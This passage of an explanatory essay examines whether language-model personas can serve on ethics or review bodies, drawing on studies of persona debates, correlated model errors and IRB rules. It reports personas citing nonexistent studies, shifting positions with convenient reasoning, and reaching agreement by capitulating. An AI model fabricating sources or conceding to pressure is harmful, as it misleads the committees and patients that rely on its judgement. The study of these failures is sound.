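| Consequentialist | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
| Virtue ethicist | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
| Catholic bioethicist | Rule 2 | – |
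| Care ethicist | Rule 2 | – |
| Kantian deontologist | – | Rule 3 |
| Legal adviser | – | Rule 2 |
| **Result** | **Rule 2, by 4 to 2** | **Rule 2, by 4 to 2** |

According to the paper's abstract, the new membership changed the final positions of all four continuing personas, but only three changed their votes. The disability-rights advocate chose rule 2 both times, and by Zohny's own account of the transcripts, it kept its position for much the same reasons.

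Both panels chose rule 2 by 4 to 2, but they differed on the more serious question of whether doctors may take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. Rule 2 does not mention taking a ventilator away, but the personas understood it to forbid this when the only purpose is to help somebody else. On that reading, rules 2 and 3 differ only when patients tie for the last ventilator. The first panel opposed taking a ventilator for another patient by 4 to 2, with the nurse and the consequentialist defending it, and the second panel opposed it by 6 to 0.

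The abstract also calls the winning policy a weighted lottery, but a hospital that adopted it would give out nearly all its ventilators by prognosis and might never need to hold the lottery.

### Did the new members change the votes?

In the first debate, the nurse and the consequentialist wanted staff to be able to move ventilators between patients because this would save more people. The consequentialist estimated six to nine extra survivors. In the second debate, the legal adviser argued that taking a ventilator from one patient for another could breach the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights, and that no English legal authority supported it. The nurse now voted for rule 2 because staff would not have to remove a ventilator from a patient who was starting to benefit. The consequentialist included lawsuits, trauma among staff and lost public trust in its calculation,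 and now found rule 2 better.

The virtue ethicist also changed its position. It had favored the lottery as an act of solidarity, but in the second debate it argued that connecting a patient to a ventilator is a promise that doctors must keep, and that only rule 3 guarantees that they will.

Zohny thinks the legal adviser and the deontologist probably caused these changes. That is plausible, because the personas' new reasons resemble the new members' arguments. But he reports only one debate for each panel, and at a temperature of 0.7 the same six personas might vote differently in a rerun. Suppose each of the four continuing personas independently changed its vote in 30% of reruns with the same panel. Three or more of them would then change about 8% of the time. If the rate were 50%, three or more would change about 31% of the time. The real rate is unknown, and Zohny acknowledges that two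 debates are too few to show how consistent the results are.

Running each panel twenty times would help, but it would not show which change in membership mattered. Zohny removed two personas and added two at once, so the nurse may have changed its vote because the legal adviser joined or because the care ethicist left. He would need to change one persona at a time to find out.

It would also help to know what o3 chooses without a persona. Zohny himself suggests that both majorities may partly reflect the model's tendency to favour options that look fair and uncontroversial. If o3 nearly always picks rule 2 on its own, the two panels' choice of that rule would be weak evidence of where care ethics and Kantian ethics agree.

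### Calculations and citations that nobody checked

The consequentialist's change of mind is the hardest to justify. In the first debate, it had already considered trauma among staff and calculated that the benefit of moving ventilators outweighed this harm by about six to one. In the second, it estimated that rule 2 would gain about 75 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by how healthy they are) through public trust, fewer lawsuits and fewer staff leaving. The scenario provides no data for either estimate. Zohny calls the new reasoning "adaptively convenient".

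Some of the evidence was also wrong. The care ethicist cited "Papadimos et al., 2021" and "Cheung et al., 2020" to support its claims about moral distress and lost public confidence, but Zohny found both attributions inaccurate. In his summary for general readers, the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, he says that personas sometimes cited studies that don't exist. Other references were sound, such as the disability-rights advocate's recollection that official guidance warned against using frailty scores for disabled people under 65. ADEPT has no way of checking sources, so the other personas saw both true and false citations and could rely on either when they voted.

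The legal adviser's claim also needs checking. Even if no English authority supports taking a ventilator from one patient to give to another, that doesn't mean English law forbids it, because the courts may never have decided the question. The nurse and the consequentialist both seem to have given the claim a lot of weight. A doctor on a real committee could check it with an outside lawyer, but the personas had only o3, which had produced the claim.

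In the first debate, the nurse proposed a version of rule 1 in which patients get a trial of five to seven days before anybody considers taking away the ventilator, with adjustments for disabled people. No persona could vote for it because the ballot offered only the four original rules. A hospital might well learn more from this proposal than from the result of the vote, and could assess it without trusting the persona that made it. This fits Zohny's description of ADEPT as a laboratory for studying disagreements rather than an oracle.

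### Arguments about who is to blame

Chance could explain much of what happened in only two debates. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* tested personas on a much larger scale, with 131 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers picked disputes that had split human readers evenly between blaming the narrator and blaming the other people. They drew 500 personas at random from about 10,800 possible combinations of demographic traits, politics and personality. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B then judged the disputes in character, from 1 (the narrator is to blame) to 5 (the others are).

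Politics and personality had the largest and most consistent effects. Authoritarian right-wing personas blamed the narrator most and libertarian left-wing ones least. Open and agreeable personas also blamed the narrator less, while conscientious ones blamed the narrator more. Older personas blamed the narrator slightly more than younger ones, and social class had no clear effect on the scores.

The effect of having a persona depended on the model. GPT-4o scored 2.86 on average without one, and every group of its personas scored lower, so a persona made it harder on the narrator. Llama 4 and Qwen3 were easier on the narrator with a persona than without. Unlike the other three models, Qwen3 also generally blamed the other people more. The same persona can therefore decide differently on another model, as in the split-or-steal game.

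The researchers treat the human average of 3 as neutral and call the lower scores a bias, but the average is 3 only because they chose disputes that split the readers evenly. When people disagree that much, a model that leans towards one side isn't necessarily mistaken. GPT-4o had also rewritten every story to about 200 words, which may have made some narrators look better or worse than in the original posts.

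GPT-4o mostly took the side of whoever it was playing. Its average was 2.72 as an outside observer, 3.30 when it imagined being the narrator, and 1.82 as the narrator's opponent. The same might happen on an ethics committee if one persona speaks for the patients in a drug trial and another for the company that runs it. Their disagreement would then show only that they have different interests, which the committee already knew when it chose them.

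### Reaching agreement by giving in

For each dispute, the researchers also had ten pairs of personas who had disagreed debate for up to five rounds. After each argument, the persona gave a new rating, and the debate ended early if the two personas' ratings were close enough. In the prompt, the researchers told the personas that they could keep or change their rating and that "intellectual honesty matters more than consistency".

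Libertarian personas reached agreement more often than authoritarian ones, which also argued for longer. Open and agreeable personas reached agreement more often too. The researchers describe this as greater persuasive success, but a persona can also reach agreement by giving in. Their own data support this reading, since personas low in openness, agreeableness or extraversion were more likely to have kept their original view when a debate ended in agreement. A panel of mostly agreeable personas and one stubborn one might therefore agree quickly on whatever the stubborn one wanted.

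The personality descriptions explain part of these results. The prompt for low agreeableness describes someone full of "distrust, immorality, selfishness, competition, arrogance, and apathy", so it is not surprising that this persona doesn't compromise. The prompt for high openness includes the statement "your views are liberal", and the one for low openness describes the person as tending to be conservative. The experiment therefore can't fully separate personality from politics, and an authoritarian right-wing persona with high openness received contradictory instructions.

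The models also became more confident as they argued. By the end, they gave a higher probability to their chosen rating, whether or not that rating had changed. The final statements alone would show two confident personas, although each may have received nothing but the other's opinion.

### A group of identical copies

Discussion may push a group in a particular direction even when no member has a persona. Psychologists have found that people who discuss a moral dilemma together become more willing to accept harm to one person for the good of many. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues tested whether models show the same utilitarian boost in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), using GPT-4.1 and five models with public weights: Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ.

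In each experiment, two or three copies of one model discussed a dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree on how acceptable an action was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Each copy then gave a private rating. For comparison, the model also rated the dilemmas on its own. The copies had names such as "Agent_1" but no personas.

One published discussion is about a parent in wartime who must hand over one of two children to be killed, or lose both. The first copy rated handing over one child at 2, and the second gave it a 3. The first then moved to 4, the second to 5, and the first to 5 as well. From the second turn on, each copy praised the other's arguments, and neither argued for a lower rating.

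To measure the boost, Keshmirian and colleagues used a statistical model of this form:

$$\log\frac{P(Y \le k)}{P(Y > k)} = \kappa_k - \beta G + b$$

Here $Y$ is the rating, $k$ is a point on the scale, $\kappa_k$ is a constant for that point, $G$ is 1 for a group and 0 for a single model, and $b$ accounts for differences between dilemmas. Being in a group multiplies the odds of a higher rating by $e^\beta$, so a positive $\beta$ means that groups give higher ratings. In dilemmas of direct harm, such as pushing somebody to their death to save five people, $\beta$ was 0.594, so the odds rose by a factor of about 1.8. In dilemmas of indirect harm, such as flipping a switch with the same result, ratings did not change significantly. Groups of three did not shift more than pairs.

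All six models showed a boost, though GPT-4.1 showed it clearly only in groups of three. The effect was largest in Gemma 3, where the odds of a higher rating rose about fivefold.

It is less certain that talking with other copies caused the shift. A group had six rounds to think, while a single model gave one argument and one rating. Perhaps a single model would also become more accepting if it reconsidered its answer six times. The ratings for direct harm may also have started near the bottom of the scale, where any discussion that made the copies less sure would tend to raise the ratings.

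The explanation for the boost is even less certain. A 2025 study by Rokosz and colleagues attributes it in human groups to greater attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that models differ from people and from one another. By their account, Qwen3 groups became generally more willing to break moral rules, while GPT-4.1 groups broke them mainly when the benefit was large. They also report that Llama 3.3 groups became more accepting even of some choices with the worst outcomes, and if that finding is right, "utilitarian" is a misleading word for the change in those groups.

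The text and the table also conflict on the results of one questionnaire. According to the text, groups became more impartial, meaning that they cared more equally about everybody's welfare. In the table, if the labels are correct, the three models with a clear change in impartiality (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and QwQ) all became less impartial, and five of the six models became more willing to harm somebody directly. If the table's signs are reversed, the impartiality results match the text, but those five models became less willing to cause harm, which would be odd for a utilitarian boost. The boost appears in all six models, so it is probably real, but these figures can't explain it.

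No model in this experiment played a Kantian, so it doesn't show how a persona panel would behave. ADEPT's second panel moved the other way, when the consequentialist gave up a rule that sacrifices some patients to save more. But that happened only once, and ADEPT's personas didn't vote before the discussion, so we can't tell what the discussion changed. A better test would have each persona vote alone and again after the debate, then compare the change with the change in a group of copies without personas. Until someone runs that test, the hospital shouldn't assume that a model that is careful with patients on its own will be as careful on a panel.

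### How much a majority vote adds

The usual argument for voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. If each voter is right more often than not, and the voters make their mistakes independently, a majority is more reliable than any one of them. Suppose, as an illustration, that five judges are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

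$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{5-k} \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84$$

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five judges are right. If each of the five judges is independently right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. But if all five always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

Most real panels are somewhere between these extremes. The correlation between two judges' errors, written ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always go wrong together. If $n$ judges have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has the same correlation, the variance of their average error is

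$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

With $m$ independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges to which the panel is equivalent:

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If six judges' errors correlate at 0.6, their votes contain as much information as those of 6/(1 + 5 × 0.6), or 1.5, independent judges. A hundred such judges would provide only as much information as 1.66 independent ones, and no panel, however large, could exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67. These figures can't be put into Condorcet's formula to calculate how often the majority will be right.

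In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

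The majority vote of the nine models was right 72% of the time, almost the same as the best single model at 71.8%. With the same error rates but independent mistakes, it would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking them to write out their reasoning first raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46.

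People share errors too, and Kohli estimates that ten of the human readers would be equivalent to four to six independent ones, depending on the set of questions. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the correct answer was defined as the one most of them gave. Even so, the models agreed on wrong answers far more often than the difficulty of the questions alone would explain.

### Different personas, similar mistakes

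Kohli did not test personas and notes that they might change the result. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tested three personas, all played by GPT-5.5 Chat. The personas judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim in 1,950 examples from six collections. A skeptic looked for unsupported details, an advocate accepted paraphrases and reasonable inferences, and a domain expert checked that the evidence covered every part of the claim. Each persona answered separately, then read the others' arguments and answered again.

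| Pair of personas | Correlation of errors, all examples | Claims from Wikipedia (WiCE) |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptic and advocate | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Skeptic and domain expert | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Advocate and domain expert | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The first column averages about 0.67, so the three personas would count as roughly 1.3 independent judges. If the hospital's five personas shared their errors to the same degree, their five votes for the drug trial would count as fewer than 1.5 independent votes. The real figure could be higher or lower, because Ji's personas checked facts and the hospital's would weigh values.

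The skeptic brought some independence to the panel, particularly on the Wikipedia claims, which can easily go slightly beyond the evidence. But the panel's rules wasted part of that independence, because two matching votes settled the question before the skeptic could use its veto. The advocate and the domain expert could therefore outvote it while making the same mistake.

The second round of discussion added little new. The typical second-round argument scored only 0.07 on a measure of how far an argument's meaning differs from everything in the first round. The personas' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. They were right about 58% of the time when they were at least 90% confident, and 63% of the time when they were between 60% and 70% confident. Ji tried seven sets of rewritten personas on 120 examples, but all of them, like the original set, got the same 49 wrong.

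Ji also compared the panel with a single judge, which did worse on some collections and better on others. The single judge was a different model, GPT-5 mini, so we can't tell from these differences whether the debate helped.

### Mixing models

A panel can also use several models, as the open-source council of philosophers from the previous section tries to do. *SynthAVE* (2026) offers some support for this. It used a panel of 21 judges, each a model with a particular prompt, to check product labels for online shops. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and at 0.34 between judges from different families. At those rates, six judges from one family would count as about 1.6 independent judges, and six from different families as about 2.2. The full panel of 21 counted as only about 2.6, but it still did better than every single judge on it.

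*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result. Its ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Two versions of a Qwen model that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models averaged 0.24. Changing the model family, prompt style or seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

In Kohli's test, the gain from mixing was smaller still. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. The most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the panel's weight fell to 1.9, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard questions. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so models from different companies may still give the same opinion. Mixing models on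 a panel seems worthwhile, but the hospital should measure how much it gains.

### Different opinions and independent judgement

Personas make a model's opinions more varied. *More Is Not More* (2026) counted the opinions that seven models gave on a range of questions and compared how varied those opinions were. In one setting, personas reduced the average number of opinions per question from 338 to 204, but those opinions covered more distinct kinds of view. Most of the gain in variety came from the first, short description of a persona. Adding personas widened the range more than adding detail to existing ones.

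Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who are less optimistic, gave eight models detailed profiles in *The Chameleon's Limit* and examined their personalities, moral reasoning and self-descriptions. The models' answers fell into a few clusters, whereas people's answers were spread across the whole range. Using more personas did not fix this. The models that played each persona most faithfully also produced the most polarised groups. A hospital that picks a model because it plays both a Kantian and a utilitarian convincingly might therefore get two extremes and few of the mixed views that most people hold.

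The two results are compatible, since a group of personas can cover more opinions than the default assistant and still leave large gaps. Neither study measured whether the personas made different mistakes. The care ethicist and the Catholic bioethicist in ADEPT gave quite different reasons for rule 2, but if o3 is wrong about how reliable the survival scores are, both personas may have relied on the same error.

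Giving every member of a panel a persona may also lower the quality of its answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared teams with and without personas in 23 small models. Personas reduced accuracy, least when they were as different as possible and most when they were similar. This fits the earlier results on expert personas and factual questions. Larger models may lose less accuracy, but a panel with both a "senior doctor" and an "experienced consultant" seems likely to be less accurate and have very little variety.

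All the figures on shared errors come from tasks with a correct answer. No one can calculate how often ADEPT's personas were wrong about the ventilators, because people disagree about which rule is right. But moral decisions also depend on facts, such as what the law allows, how well a score predicts survival and how often a drug harms the liver. The hospital could ask its five personas a few hundred factual questions with known answers, count how often they make the same mistakes, and calculate the panel's weight on those questions. For the moral part of the decision, it can only assess the personas' reasons, and a reason is no better because four more copies of the model repeat it. Even if the panel shared very few errors, it would still be unclear who is responsible for the vote if a patient in the trial is harmed.

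## Whether personas can fill the seats of an ethics or oversight body

Organisations set up ethics bodies to do several jobs. A persona might do one fairly well and be useless for another, so it helps to look at each separately.

### What ethics bodies do

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists six things such a board could do for a company that develops AI. It could advise the directors, oversee the release of models and research, help assess particular risks, review how the company manages risk overall, interpret the company's ethical principles, or receive reports from whistleblowers. Most boards can only advise. In 2023, the only one that could make binding decisions was Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule Facebook and Instagram on what users may post.

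A hospital ethics committee normally helps patients, families and staff with difficult decisions about care. The American Medical Association wants these committees to advise rather than decide. Nobody has to follow their recommendations, but a doctor who doesn't should explain why.

A drug trial goes to a research ethics committee, which has much more power. In the United States this is called an institutional review board, or IRB. Under the federal rules in HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), an IRB can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and can stop a study that has caused unexpected serious harm. The hospital's managers may reject a study the IRB has approved, but they may not approve one it hasn't. These rules cover research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and the Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for trials of new drugs.

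The hospital that lets five personas approve a drug trial has therefore given them the powers of an IRB.

### Access to facts

An IRB can check how a trial is going without relying on the researcher's account. It can send someone to watch staff explain the risks to patients and ask for their consent. It must also decide which studies need confirmation from someone other than the researchers that nothing important has changed.

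A persona can draw only on what the model learned in training and what someone gives it to read. For the five-persona committee, that person may well be the researcher who wants approval. If the file leaves out three patients with liver damage, the Socrates persona can ask excellent questions about the file and still not find out about those patients.

Human boards have this problem too. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may withhold or misrepresent information, or bury it in long documents. They suggest combining several sources and building good relationships with a few trusted employees. A model has an advantage with long documents because it can read thousands of pages in an evening. With the right tools, it could also search the hospital's records itself, but only those the operator lets it open.

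A persona would probably do worse in the seats held by trusted employees. A nurse might tell a persona something she wouldn't tell a colleague, just as the students in the ethics class were more willing to question personas than one another. But she would have to believe that her employer wasn't reading the conversation.

### Independence and the power to refuse

An employee who sits on her company's ethics board may fear for her career if she opposes a product. A persona has the advantage of having no career to protect, but whoever writes its prompt can change its views.

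Schuett and colleagues think that removing a board member should require a special majority and a special reason, and that nobody should lose a seat over a substantive decision. An operator can remove a persona's opinions by changing the prompt, without any vote, and people outside the hospital may never find out. The operator can also rerun the meeting with the same prompt. If a panel approves a trial in 30% of runs, the chance of at least one approval in five independent runs is $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83%. The hospital could then keep only the transcript it likes.

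An outside organisation could prevent this by holding the prompts, fixing the model and the number of runs before it sees the case, and publishing every result. The panel would then be about as independent as that organisation, and the hospital would have to check who funds the organisation.

A persona can easily refuse to approve a trial, but the refusal also has to stop the trial. An IRB's refusal does this by law. A hospital could write software that blocks patient enrolment until a panel of personas approves, but someone at the hospital could switch the software off.

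Boards without legal power can still embarrass a company by resigning. In 2022, Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board. Nine of the eleven members resigned publicly. If a persona wrote a resignation letter, the company could keep the seat filled by starting a new session with the same persona.

### Accountability and standing

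An IRB that rejects a study has to give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. Personas could do this quite well, since they can explain a decision at length and answer objections. But the explanation may not describe what produced the decision, as the economic games with steered models showed. A persona that has to defend an approval a year later will write a new explanation based on the transcript, and it may be running on a newer version of the model.

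If a patient dies, a court can ask the chair of an ethics committee what she knew and why she voted as she did, and she may lose her position or reputation. A persona has no position or reputation to lose, so the responsibility stays with the people who chose to rely on it. Listing five personas under an approval can wrongly suggest that five members share that responsibility.

HHS requires each IRB to keep a list of its members by name, with their degrees, experience and any ties to the institution. An accurate list for the five personas would show the same model, developer and prompt writer for every member.

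Some members also represent other people. The American Medical Association wants at least one community representative on a hospital's ethics committee. *IRB membership* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an institutional review board to have at least five members, including one who has no ties to the institution and no close relative there. A ward nurse on a committee can ask her colleagues about a proposal, and they can complain if she misrepresents them. A nurse persona might raise the same objection that most nurses would, but nurses did not choose the persona and cannot replace it.

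### The case for persona members

Personas could help with some of the faults of real committees, including delay. Axon's old board held two official meetings a year. Meta's Oversight Board must give its members eight weeks' notice of an in-person meeting and two days' notice of a remote one. A persona panel can discuss an urgent case at any hour and finish within minutes.

A panel of personas can also leave a better record. IRB minutes have to include the votes, the reasons for any rejection or required change, and a summary of the disputed issues, while a system such as ADEPT saves every word of the discussion. A critic who suspects that one misleading sentence in the file decided the case can remove it and rerun the meeting several times, which nobody can do with a human committee.

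Personas could also raise concerns that no committee member has thought of. When an IRB regularly reviews research on people whose ability to make decisions is impaired, the federal rules require it only to consider including someone who knows about working with them. A small hospital may not find anyone. A persona of an advocate for dementia patients could still raise a useful question, such as how staff will notice that a patient wants to leave the trial but can't say so.

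A more ambitious argument is that some members of an ethics body may not need to represent people, because their job is to make sure that each serious moral theory is considered.

### A parliament of moral theories

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a similar body for a person who doesn't know which moral theory is right. She imagines a parliament to which each theory sends delegates, in proportion to how likely she thinks the theory is to be true. Bostrom called this a kind of metaphor that was probably not exactly correct. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives a more definite version, in which the delegates bargain and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

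In their example, Kira is choosing dinner and is unsure about four moral views. Her credence in each view, or how likely she thinks it is to be true, determines its share of 100 delegates.

| View | Delegates | Dishes it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40 | Pork pie, which Kira would enjoy most |
| The welfare of humans and animals such as pigs matters, but that of clams is negligible | 30 | Linguine with clams |
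| The welfare of all animals matters, including clams | 10 | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20 | Linguine or curry |

If Kira follows the view she finds most likely, she orders the pork pie, although she is 60% sure that this is wrong. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which she gives a 30 + 20 = 50% chance of being permissible. Neither method considers how serious a mistake would be under each view. A slightly less enjoyable dinner is a small loss on the human-welfare view, while the linguine does serious harm on the view that includes clams.

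Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates bargain as if a lottery will settle the matter, with each dish's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Suppose the delegates who object only to pork vote for the curry, and the rest vote for the one dish their view permits. The pie then has a 40% chance, and the other two dishes have 30% each. The 60 delegates who object to the pie have a strong reason to offer the other 40 a deal.

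Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry because no group strongly objects to it. But the curry is the worst of the three dishes for the human-welfare delegates, so they would prefer any lottery that gives the other dishes a chance to a guaranteed curry. To accept the curry, they would need something in return, such as support in a later vote or a tastier curry on the menu. The procedure allows both kinds of deal, but the example doesn't describe one, and Newberry and Ord acknowledge that it has too little detail for a formal verdict.

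The lottery never takes place. After the bargaining, the dish with the most votes wins, so that an option with hardly any support can't win by luck. Newberry and Ord stipulate that the delegates don't know this, since real politicians would soon notice. Personas might make the trick practical, because a new session starts without any memory of earlier votes and the prompt can describe the lottery as real. However, a model trained on the paper might infer that there is no lottery.

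So a hospital could use theory personas as delegates without mistaking them for people. But the parliament helps one person make up her own mind. Kira sets the credences herself and stays responsible for what she orders. An ethics committee decides about risks to patients, whose credences may be quite different from those of the person setting up the panel. If the hospital appoints one Kantian and one utilitarian, it gives the two theories equal weight, perhaps without thinking about it. It is also unclear how many seats Socrates or a ward nurse should get, because neither is a theory that could be true or false.

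Newberry and Ord point out that the parliament can also contradict itself. Suppose three theories each have a third of the delegates and rank three options as follows.

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | A | B | C |
| Theory 2 | B | C | A |
| Theory 3 | C | A | B |

Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the chair first holds a vote between A and B and then puts the winner against C, C wins. If the chair starts with B and C, A wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the outcome without changing any prompts.

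### Choosing the delegates and vouching for them

A human board can fail because of who is appointed to it. Two of the eight members of Google's external AI council were so controversial that employees petitioned to remove them, and Google shut the council down a week after announcing it. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a separate committee with enough time and expertise should often choose the first members, and that the board will be more independent if it then chooses their successors.

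A persona panel needs at least as much care, because it has a much larger pool of candidates. A hospital that wants its trial approved could choose whichever of Socrates, Machiavelli and various utilitarians is likely to approve it, without telling any persona how to vote. It could also choose between versions of one character, such as a Socrates based on the *Apology* and one based on the *Crito*. An independent group would have to choose the characters and their source texts, ideally before anybody knows which cases will come up.

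Somebody would also have to vouch for the portrayals, because personas have no equivalent of a doctor's licence. A scholar of Plato could confirm that a passage exists, that scholars defend the persona's reading of it, and that the persona has mentioned the main alternative, but not that Socrates would have approved the drug trial. Even experts on Dennett, who was alive to answer for himself, picked out his real answers only about half the time.

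A dead person can't approve a trial, because approval involves reading the plan, perhaps asking for changes, and being able to withdraw support if patients fall ill. "Gandhi approved the trial" is therefore false, whatever a model playing Gandhi has written. If a committee consults such a persona, its minutes should instead use claims like "This passage by Gandhi supports the trial", which may be true and which anyone who has read the passage can argue about.

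### Two proposals

The programmer Mark Watson (2023) sketched a moral adviser based on Mother Teresa, Mahatma Gandhi and Ralph Waldo Emerson in *A Thought Experiment on Building a Safe AI*, the last chapter of a book about programming with language models. He chose them because they had high moral standards and wrote a lot about their beliefs. A program searches a collection of quotations for the three passages that best match the user's question. One model writes advice with those passages in its prompt. A second model, the adjudicator, gives the advice two one-word ratings, one for how well it answers the question and one for how moral it is.

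The design at least shows the model some text instead of relying on a famous name. But it joins the passages without saying who wrote them, which can hide disagreements. Mother Teresa spent her life caring for the poor, but Emerson, in his essay "Self-Reliance", complains about being told he has a duty to help poor people in general and asks, "Are they my poor?" A user who wants to know whether to give money away should hear that two of her three advisers disagree.

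In Watson's test, the adjudicator rated the same advice, to be honest and kind to a friend, as a response to three prompts: how to be fair to a friend, a wish to go to Europe, and how to steal a friend's money. It rated the advice "Excellent" for being moral all three times. That is defensible even for the third prompt, since honesty is good advice for a would-be thief. But Watson never gave the adjudicator any bad advice, so the test doesn't show that it can reject bad advice.

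In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Stothers describes a larger project called the Singularity Council. It has ten invented members, including Zero, a "Red Team Architect" who looks for flaws, and Mara, a philosopher. Usually no more than four members answer a question. Stothers built it alone on a phone and runs it for $25 a month. By comparison, Meta's Oversight Board has a yearly budget of $20 million.

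Stothers argues that most chatbots tend to agree with their users, whereas the council's advice has survived criticism from a member whose only job is to find problems. The council also passes its earlier decisions on to new sessions and publishes its discussions unedited, which lets outsiders look for mistakes. These features are sensible for any advisory system.

The post also claims that "This is not roleplay", because each member has a different function. But all ten run on one model, DeepSeek Chat, so the different functions apparently come from instructions. Zero could still be useful, since a model may well find more flaws when it is told to look for them. The post reports no test of this, and Stothers asks readers for scrutiny. A fair test would be to plant known errors in a set of plans and compare how many the council finds with how many one model finds when simply asked to list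 the flaws, using the same amount of computing.

The council's only principle is not to let anyone die. It is a good principle for the free crisis line on the same website, but it couldn't settle the ventilator case, where there aren't enough machines for everyone.

### Decisions that no human has faced

Another objection to moral exemplars is that their lives give no guidance on some of the decisions AI may bring. This objection comes from a debate about training future AI systems to behave like good people. *Taking the Training Wheels Off*, an online essay, uses Atticus Finch, the upright lawyer in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, as its example. Asking what he would do helps with ordinary human problems, but nobody knows what he would do with abilities far beyond a human's, and he might use them badly.

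One reader replied that a model can work out the character's values and way of reasoning and apply them with its own greater intelligence, so it doesn't have to guess his actions. The essayist answered that this is still guesswork, like choosing the kindest child in a class of 30 pre-schoolers and trying to work out from that child's values how an adult should live. The essayist would be impressed if a model trained on the values of *Beowulf*, an Old English poem about warriors and monsters, worked out for itself that animal welfare matters.

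*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts Anthropic's persona selection model as roughly true but still expects a good persona to fail in a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. One reason is that the training data contains no real example of a superintelligence. Another is that the heavy training on programming and mathematics that might produce one is very different from how people grow up, so its values might develop differently. A reader pointed out that people who found a way to become vastly more intelligent would have no example to follow either. Another reader thought that the values from earlier training would mostly persist as the model improved.

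The objection matters little for a hospital, because most drug trials resemble earlier ones. It matters more for an AI company's board that has to decide whether to release a system with abilities nobody has seen before. The reply about values is reasonable, but the Socrates and Picard examples show that two different answers can fit the same character even in an ordinary case. The further a case is from the character's record, the more of the answer has to come from the model. A board that consults Socrates about releasing such a system is mostly consulting the model, which it could do without the persona.

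The human members haven't faced such a decision either, but they can order tests, delay the release until the results arrive, and be held accountable for what they decide.

### Outside evaluators and auditors

In 2026, people have sought oversight of AI companies from outside evaluators who work within the company and from external auditors, among others. Both depend on access and independence. An evaluator who sees only a finished presentation can't discover much, and an auditor who needs the company's permission to publish may have to withhold the worst findings.

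Schuett and colleagues expect a board's most objective information to come from external reviewers and the company's internal auditors. They also warn that a company can use funding as leverage. Meta reduces this risk by paying for its Oversight Board several years in advance through a trust. A persona panel doesn't provide access or independence by itself. An evaluator could ask a burglar persona for ideas about what to test, but she would still need access to the system to try them.

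A panel that runs on the company's own model also has a conflict of interest, because the model would be helping to decide whether to release its successor. An IRB member with a conflicting interest may not take part in a review except to provide information. The same rule would be sensible here, and it would bar the panel from voting.

### Five uses, from safest to riskiest

Personas are safest to use for rehearsal. Before a meeting, a researcher can practise answering questions from a sceptical nurse persona, or a committee can try out its procedure on an invented case. Participants need to know that the case is practice, and somebody should correct the persona's mistakes afterwards. The real meeting may be harder than the rehearsal, because models have difficulty playing manipulative characters.

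Next, the committee can ask several personas for objections to a proposal and ignore those that don't hold up. The nurse persona's own proposal in the ventilator debate was useful in this way. Somebody has to check every factual claim and citation. The committee should also occasionally ask the model for objections without a persona, to see whether the characters add anything.

A persona that serves as a non-voting adviser can do more harm because it takes part in the real discussion. The role would fit existing federal rules, which let an IRB invite experts to help but not to vote. The committee would need to publish the model's name, the full prompt and who wrote it. Members should write down their own views before consulting the persona, as people should when they consult one at home.

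A persona serving as an adviser could also have the power to send a study to the full committee, but it should never be able to approve one. A false alarm would mean an extra meeting, whereas a wrong approval could injure patients. This is the reverse of the federal rules for a single reviewer, who may approve certain low-risk studies but must leave any rejection to the full committee.

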